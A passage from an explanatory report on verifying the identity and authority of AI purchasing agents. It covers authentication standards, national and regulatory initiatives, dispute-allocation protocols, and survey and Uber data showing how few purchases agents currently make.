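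Otsuka and colleagues' assessment gives some support to both sides. They rate SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs short-lived certificates, as ready for use. They find that SAML, an older login standard, fails because it assumes a person at a browser, and that OAuth works for a single grant but not for the chains across companies discussed earlier. The supplier can therefore use existing standards for an order that comes directly from the manufacturer's agent, but the case for a new standard is stronger when the order passes through a purchasing firm and a broker.

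China is taking a more centralised approach. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, which relies on the South China Morning Post, reports a seven-part national standard for connecting AI agents that includes a unified identity management system for all agents. Such a system would have the strengths and dangers of the central registries discussed earlier. So far it is only a plan, as are Estonia's digital identities for agents.

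On 8 September 2026, five American financial regulators stated that banks may accept digitally signed credentials when checking a customer's identity. Trevor Butterworth of Indicio sees this as a way to settle who can vouch for a buyer. A bank would be a good issuer for the supplier because it already knows the manufacturer and its accounts. But the statement covers credentials that banks accept, not ones they issue, and a bank that vouched for a customer's agent would take on a new risk.

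Someone also has to bear the loss when a check fails. The American Arbitration Association has introduced the Legal Context Protocol, which lets agents find and verify a deal's terms, governing law and dispute procedure. Google and IBM are among its backers. Under such a protocol, the supplier and the manufacturer could agree before the order who pays if the agent exceeds its authority. An impostor would agree to any terms, so the protocol helps only once the supplier knows whom it is dealing with.

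### How much agents buy

Polls suggest that agents are already common. In a Seon survey of 2,026 American adults, 68% reported using an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, and half were uncomfortable letting one use their card details. DataDome reports that 21% of consumers have used agents that decide or buy automatically. The consultancy Bain expects such agents to account for $300 billion to $500 billion of American trade by 2030.

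Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026. Agents placed 500 of the food orders and booked four of the rides, which is fewer than two in a million. The true number could be higher, because Uber can count only the agents it recognises and may miss those that use a customer's app or browser. But it would have to be thousands of times higher to make agents a noticeable part of Uber's business. The polls count any personal task, not only purchases, so someone who asks an agent for a news summary every morning counts as a weekly user even if they have never bought anything through it.

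Such small numbers make it hard to learn from experience which checks work. If one in a hundred of those 504 orders had been fraudulent, Uber would have faced about five frauds. A check that stops only 80% of frauds has about a one-in-three chance of stopping all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), in which case its results would be the same as a perfect check's.
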